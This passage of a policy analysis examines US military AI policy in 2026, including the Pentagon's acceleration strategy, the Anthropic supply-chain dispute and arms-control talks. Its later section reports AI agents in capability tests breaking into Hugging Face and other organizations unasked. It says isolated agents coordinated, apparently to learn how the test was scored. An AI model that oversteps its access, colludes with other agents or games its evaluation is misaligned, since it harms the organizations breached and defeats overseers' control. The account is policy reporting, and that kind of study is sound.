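| Suppliers | Wider choice of companies | "Any lawful use" wording in AI contracts within 180 days | No company may be able to disable a system that forces depend on |
| Speed | Faster buying and hiring | Newest models in use within 30 days of public release | Frontier models available "without delay" |

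Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Many readers took "alignment" as AI researchers use it, to mean that a system pursues the goals people intended. But the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the Pentagon learns and fields new systems, so Hegseth may have meant, at least partly, agreement between offices. Either way, he told his staff to accept more risk to move faster.

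He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. The strategy still requires the Pentagon to use AI lawfully, and it left the directive in force.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that this was the Pentagon's third strategy for accelerating AI in four years, so the push for speed predates Hegseth. Earlier leaders had presented caution as a condition for adopting AI, but Hegseth mostly presented it as an obstacle. He wrote that American companies' innovation was fuelling an "AI arms race", which supports Scharre's point that commercial competition drives much of the race.

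The Pentagon next revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It did so in April without an announcement. According to NDTV, the doctrine says that "a human initiates actions" in current systems and that AI is expected to initiate them in future ones, with people monitoring. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But it also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them.

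A Pentagon official replied that humans stay in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. The Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years, so the Iran war probably wasn't its main cause.

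The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required him to review it every year after that. No new version seems to be public. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the memorandum also rescinded Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance". This appears to have removed the list of forbidden uses. Some of those uses are illegal anyway, and Congress had separately backed human control of nuclear weapons. But no American statute sets how much a human must be involved when a weapon kills, so the main limit there is a policy that Hegseth can rewrite.

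The June memorandum is more careful than the January strategy. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines "controllable" as able to be monitored and corrected. It also orders research into keeping systems under control and a joint strategy on AI risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on rights as lip service. That seems too harsh a judgment of the technical sections, which give named officials deadlines.

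Still, much of what the memorandum says about control concerns companies. It requires that no supplier or adversary be able to switch off or secretly change a system that American forces rely on. This makes sense in a war, but if a model starts to misbehave, its developer may know best how to stop it. The agency would need to be able to stop it without the developer. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as detecting and recovering from failures and attacks, but does not assign this work to anyone, though the classified annex may.

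### A command for autonomous warfare

New organizations followed the new rules. In July, Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026) that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for unmanned systems, who would answer directly to the department's leaders. In early October, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in the peacetime armed forces. The command was meant to address a buying system that couldn't keep up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Army Times, 2026).

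Two months later, the Pentagon set deadlines for building the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It wants to choose a commander for the president to nominate by early January and to establish the command by October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as shaky. Rosen thought armed forces change when officers can build a career on a new way of fighting, and this command would give them a reason to specialize in autonomy. It would also give a senior general a reason to oppose limits on autonomous weapons.

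Ordinary staff were adopting AI too. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that more than 800,000 people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, soon after its launch in December 2025.

This does not prove that success in battle caused the build-up. The January strategy came before the Iran war and before anyone outside government knew about AI's part in the Venezuelan operation. AI's performance in Ukraine had probably already persuaded many officers. The Pentagon's leaders did not publicly accept that the wars of 2026 gave them any reason to slow down.

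### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on what the armed forces could do with its models, and the Pentagon punished it. According to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on:

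- mass surveillance of Americans;
- lethal autonomous warfare.

These are close to two of the red lines that just over half of IST's respondents chose. The Pentagon says it already follows the law on surveillance and keeps humans in charge of critical decisions, so the two sides may have largely agreed on what the Pentagon would do in practice, but they disagreed about who should decide. Hegseth's January strategy had also ordered "any lawful use" wording for AI contracts throughout the department, which made it harder to grant one company an exception.

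The dispute became public in February. On 4 March Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices calling it a supply chain risk under two different laws. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but did not cover the rest of the federal government. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force.

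Anthropic sued in two courts because there were two designations:

1. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one designation was unlawful. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model.
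2. In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

The majority in Washington did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would change Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. In his reading, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

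A U.S. appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk but delayed the effect of its ruling (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases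 since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to do so.

The Pentagon's worry was legitimate, because officers can't plan an operation around software that might refuse part of it, and few people would want a company to make military decisions during a war. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and bought another company's model. The designation went further by restricting what contractors could use. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos a few weeks after the notices, so worry about the company can't have been equally strong across the department.

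The June memorandum turned the lesson of this dispute into general policy. Nguyen and Horowitz assess it in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The council's introduction to the article says that many people see the memorandum's rule on ending contracts as a response to the fight with Anthropic. The security establishment used its power against an attempt at restraint, and whatever the courts decide, other companies now know that they can lose more than a contract if they set limits on military use.

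### Bills, summits and the United Nations

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The bill would put into law much of what Anthropic had wanted in a contract, but it hasn't passed. The Vanguard USA mentions another Senate bill, on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which could help officials learn of failures that a company would prefer not to disclose.

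The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must study systems much more capable than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and how the armed forces should adopt and govern them. Its report is due in early 2027. Because the committee has to consider adversaries' progress as well as risks, its findings could support either restraint or a faster build-up.

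There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a convention on especially harmful conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging governments to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to negotiating one. The United States and Russia were among the five, though the United States had not opposed a similar resolution a year earlier. The Geneva group was supposed to finish its work by the convention's review conference in November 2026.

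Governments commit to less at a separate series of summits on military AI, whose statements aren't binding. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a set of principles. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

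Support for limits remains broad among countries with little prospect of leading in military AI, but the countries with the most to give up have moved away from even voluntary promises while AI was becoming more useful in war. This counts against the idea that governments will show restraint once AI's use in war is clear. A change of American president explains part of the shift, and a later administration could sign again.

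### What China has made public

China publishes much less about its forces than the United States does, but it has made its goals public. Its 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving toward "intelligentized" forms, by which Chinese strategists mean the use of AI throughout the armed forces. Researchers at Georgetown University have used thousands of procurement notices to show that the Chinese military buys AI from private companies and universities as well as state arms makers. In October 2025 Reuters reported on notices and patents that pointed to military interest in DeepSeek's models, drone swarms and robot dogs that could scout together. Procurement notices show what the military wants to buy, but they don't show whether those systems work.

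China has also proposed limits. In a 2021 paper for the Geneva talks, it said that humans should keep control of military AI. In November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its 2018 definition covers only weapons that have all of five traits. Among these are that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban and keep developing nearly everything it is known to be working on.

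Nobody outside China can say whether its armed forces follow stricter rules in private, so American planners tend to assume that they don't. The June memorandum, for example, says that competitors use AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Chinese planners who read about the Pentagon's targeting doctrine could easily think the same about the United States.

### Does racing lower safety standards?

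In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race weakens the standards that keep military technology safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. They wrote before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy is a useful test of their argument.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society will put up with, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit equal to the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should measure a technology's risks and a democratic society should decide which of them to accept.

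From there Khlaaf and Myers West argue as follows:

1. Governments have not set any such threshold for AI.
2. AI companies and organizations devoted to AI safety have filled the gap themselves, using a supposed race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify accepting more danger.
3. They have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and loosened their meanings, so that a model can appear to have passed a strict test when nobody has said what result would count as failure.
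4. Armed forces then rely on systems that fail unpredictably or that adversaries can exploit, which leaves the United States weaker against China.

The argument goes beyond a plea for caution because its last step is that racing could bring about the disadvantage it is supposed to prevent. The argument also raises a problem for Ortega's proposed "national security case", since a developer could write a persuasive one even if nobody had decided how much risk was too much.

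The Pentagon's best answer is that delay is dangerous too. Iraqi troops who had only rifles against Islamic State's drones would have welcomed an imperfect jammer. Hegseth's memo of 28 September on defences against drones makes this case better than the January strategy does, and a safety engineer could accept most of its provisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo requires commanders to weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using a system, bars one service from repeating another's safety review without a new reason, and lets officials give temporary approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. It also counts a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

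Khlaaf and Myers West also overstate some things. American citizens had little say in how safe nuclear weapons should be, because the government kept most of the relevant facts secret. Officials who worry about loss of control don't necessarily want an excuse to lower standards, and many of them want stricter testing. But the two researchers are right that the January strategy has gaps. Hegseth declared one risk greater than another without estimating either, and he didn't say how unreliable a system would have to be before speed stopped being worth it.

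Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objected that the strategy measures success by how fast the Pentagon deploys AI, not by whether the AI works. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on missions. But he asked for monthly reports on deployment speed and didn't ask for comparable reports on failures.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, who surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their requirements weren't in line with the guidelines,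 and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for the office that helps teams follow the guidelines. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the others.

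## The response to AI agents that breached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from American companies broke into other organizations' computers without anyone asking them to. The break-ins show how governments respond when AI does visible harm and nobody disputes its role, because the developers said their agents were responsible. They don't test the prediction directly, since they weren't acts of terrorism or war.

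### What the agents did

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications.

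These incidents are closer to loss of control than any known attack by terrorists or hackers is. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out. But the attack did much less damage than other focusing events, such as oil spills and earthquakes, and the other disclosures came out over several months.

### What governments did next

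| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, which covers incident reporting and audits | Restraint, proposed |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Investigation |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Defence |
| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House accord | Restraint, voluntary |
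| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into leading AI companies | Investigation |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Defence and build-up |
| 5 October | New York City's council holds a hearing on AI risk | Investigation |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own task force | Defence and build-up |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens controls on AI chips | Competition with China |
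| 20 November | The treasury secretary describes a Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | Restraint, with no published text |
| 3 December | The Force and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord | Restraint, voluntary |

Investigations don't belong to any of the four kinds of action, though they can lead to restraint. Axios reported that the FTC, which protects consumers and competition, had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may not have prompted it.

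Some of the defensive work also predated the breaches. The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate the repair of software flaws, in July, but the president had ordered it on 2 June.

The table leaves out AI adoption because it was already well under way. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The June memorandum directing security agencies to adopt AI quickly stayed in force.

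### The White House accord

The accord is the closest the federal government has come to limiting the developers since the breaches. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it.

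The companies gave more details when they met the Force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by the end of the year the companies will announce how their internal controls will "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is plainly a response to the summer's breaches. They also committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. But the standards are internal, so each company can apparently decide how strict to make them.

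None of this prevents a company from training or releasing a model, and hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little. The accord would matter more if an auditor found that a model's agents could escape from tests and the company then held the model back. OpenAI made a similar sacrifice voluntarily in September, when it paused training its latest models after disclosing that agents had probed US government sites.

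Auditing may also get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force on AI. This is roughly what people mean when they predict that the security agencies will take over, but the first goal in Trump's announcement was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement also promised to protect Americans' interests.

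The Force divided up its work at its first meeting, on 15 October.

| Person | Background | Part in the Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; formerly head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Chairs it and jointly leads work on the accord |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer; formerly at Uber | Reporting of incidents and response to them |
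| Scott Kupor | Head of the government's personnel office; formerly a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Trump's former AI czar | Leads a study of risks, from outside government |

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists the assignments, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* provides most of the biographies. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The four leaders are lawyers, executives and investors, and none seems to have worked as an AI researcher.

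Michael is designing the system through which companies will report breaches, but his department is also one of their customers and has been fighting Anthropic in court. A company might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its model had misbehaved if it feared losing contracts. The Pentagon does have a good reason to want the information, though, because it runs the same companies' models on its own networks.

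The White House has released few details about the Force's charter. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, says the aim is to answer threats from advanced AI without imposing burdens that make companies less competitive.

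The most important question in the reported charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. Officials have given mixed signals about it:

- Clayton's office stressed voluntary standards over mandatory federal restrictions.
- The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.
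- Two days later Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

Clayton's other remarks also support both moving fast and enforcing rules. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." He has also said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He probably means all of this. A government can try to develop AI first and still punish companies for the harm their products cause, but it has to decide what to do when the rules would slow its own country's progress.

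Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. These are good models, but both agencies have legal power to inspect and punish companies. Under Clayton, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and won more than $10 billion in penalties and repayments, but the Force has to leave enforcement to the FTC and the Justice Department. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

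So far the Force has set up committees, commissioned the risk study and agreed dates with the companies. Its own report should be due in the first half of February 2027. The exact date depends on whether the 120 days began with the announcement or the first meeting.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its six functions amount to coordinating the department's AI cases, setting priorities for them, working with the Force and advising on policy (National Law Review, 2026). The FBI and the department's National Security Division take part.

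The memorandum lists as threats foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The summer's breaches don't fit this list very well. American hacking law generally applies to people who break into a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Trump said in September that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses of AI, but this is more convincing for criminals than for agents that nobody told to commit a crime. Civil lawsuits may cover some of these cases, and Kupor has mentioned product-liability law.

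The department also wants the task force to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" and to take over the work of an AI task force from January. That earlier task force was apparently the one Trump ordered in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes that order. If they are the same, the officials coordinating the response to AI crime may also sue states that try to regulate AI. According to the National Law Review, investigations could slow down because prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open or settle a case.

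### Talking to China

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could keep either government from mistaking a breach by AI agents for an attack by the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Players in RAND's exercise about rogue AI had this problem, so they wanted a back channel to Beijing.

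A channel is only useful if both sides know when to use it. The fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. China might not want to report that one of its models had escaped, and American officials might not believe such a report.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that people needed to be careful with AI but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

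The agreement would be significant if it held, because the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, leaves open the use of completely autonomous systems. But the agreement is known mainly from Bessent's description, and the Chinese statement that Rediff quotes is only about keeping AI under human control in general. The word "major" could also exclude a lot. For example, the agreement might allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small skirmish, which could then grow.

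New American chip controls came into force on the day of the meeting. Chinese companies had been using restricted chips through data centres in other countries, so the Commerce Department now required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The United States was thus trying to manage AI accidents with China while also trying to keep China from catching up in AI.

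Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk with China because he is confident in the American lead in AI. If Chan is right, talks could become harder as China catches up. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's main steps followed the November attack on its benefits system, not the agents' breaches, although the prime minister used the occasion to talk about loss of control.

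OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal. The warning Australia's cyber agency issued with its allies in June was about protecting networks, and Australia has no obvious way to control how an American company tests its agents in the United States. Many governments are in the same position, and if they want restraint they will probably have to persuade the US government.

### Congress after the elections

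Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 House seats, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress is therefore more likely to pass a law on AI, but Trump could veto it. To override him, Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

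The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it ten days after the Hugging Face attack ended. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. In its original form it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive. Politico reported that her version would also:

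- expand incident reporting;
- require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI helps build new models with little human involvement.

Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. He hopes to get the summer's version approved before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" for stopping their AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus whose plans include investigating AI incidents quickly and advising Congress on them. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

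Washington responded faster to a suspected gain for China than to American companies losing control of their AI agents. On 29 October The New York Times reported that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia was close to a woman whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. The Commerce Department issued its chip rule 18 days later, and the leaders of both parties in the House soon supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Nearly five months after the agents' breaches, there was still no federal law or binding federal rule for developers in response. The spying scandal increased support for chip bills that already existed, but a bill on AI developers was also ready.

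### What drove the response

The breaches clearly changed what officials were talking about. The accord's dates and controls deal directly with agents getting into systems where they don't belong, and Clayton used one of the incidents to argue for reporting. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) also placed the Force's creation in the wake of agents going rogue. But most of the remedies were already available:

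- The June order had set up voluntary reviews of new models.
- A draft House bill from the same week would have made large developers report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.
- Illinois lawmakers had passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

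As Kingdon's theory predicts, officials turned to proposals that were already prepared. They chose the least demanding versions, making audits voluntary and leaving incident reporting to be studied.

Public alarm probably affected when Trump announced the Force, which he did a month before the elections. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump had earlier called fears about AI a "hoax". Still, much of the public anger was about data centres and higher electricity bills, and people angry about those didn't necessarily have a view on rogue agents. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

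Company lobbying is harder to assess because different parts of the industry wanted different things. The heads of several AI companies said in the autumn that governments should help supervise development, though it wasn't clear how much supervision they would accept. A technology trade group lobbied for a national standard that would override state laws. A voluntary accord suited both, because it let companies show concern without accepting a regulator. Kupor's career in venture capital may make him sympathetic to the industry, but he has said that the government won't take companies' word that their products are safe.

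Rivalry with China best explains why the limits are weak. Kupor argued in an interview that slowing down wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Trump has used the same argument against regulation. A player in the stag hunt version of the simple racing game reasons this way when it doesn't expect its rival to hold back.

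But the administration hasn't always put the AI race with China first. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. CNN reported that Trump also wants to preserve the economic gains from AI. Winning the race and preserving those gains are both reasons not to slow American companies, but the two goals conflict when an American company wants to sell to China.

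### A first step or a race?

There is a good case that governments normally begin this way. The president created the Force 12 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while the Pentagon took eight months to order the creation of Cyber Command after the 2008 breach of its classified networks. Nobody is known to have died in the summer's incidents, so it would be strange to expect a response as large as the one that followed the September 2001 attacks. Officials also need to know how often agents escape before they can write sensible rules, and they would learn this from a reporting system. Aviation regulators rely heavily on this kind of information. If Clayton gets mandatory reporting and Kupor gets a way to check companies' claims, the government will have much of what Wasil and colleagues said it lacked in 2024.

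There is a case that the United States is presenting a race for AI leadership as a safety effort. The Force's instructions put American leadership first and ask for a warning about excessive regulation. The Justice Department's memorandum also starts from the need to protect the American lead. Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare the same week Trump announced the Force. The developers whose agents escaped will choose their own auditors and apparently write their own standards. Trahan and Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, questioned whether the task force would lead to real protection.

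The word "label" is a little unfair, because officials have been open about wanting to lead in AI. They also seem sincerely worried about agents that break into computer systems. But so far they have chosen only measures that place almost no burden on the leading companies, so nobody knows whether they would put leadership or safety first if safety required a delay.

The February report could help show which view is right. If the Force recommends mandatory reporting, with penalties and government inspectors, that would support the more charitable view, even if Congress took another year to act. If it recommends more voluntary promises and asks Congress to override stricter state laws, the critics will have been largely right. Another breach before then would be an even better test, because the companies have now promised to prevent one.
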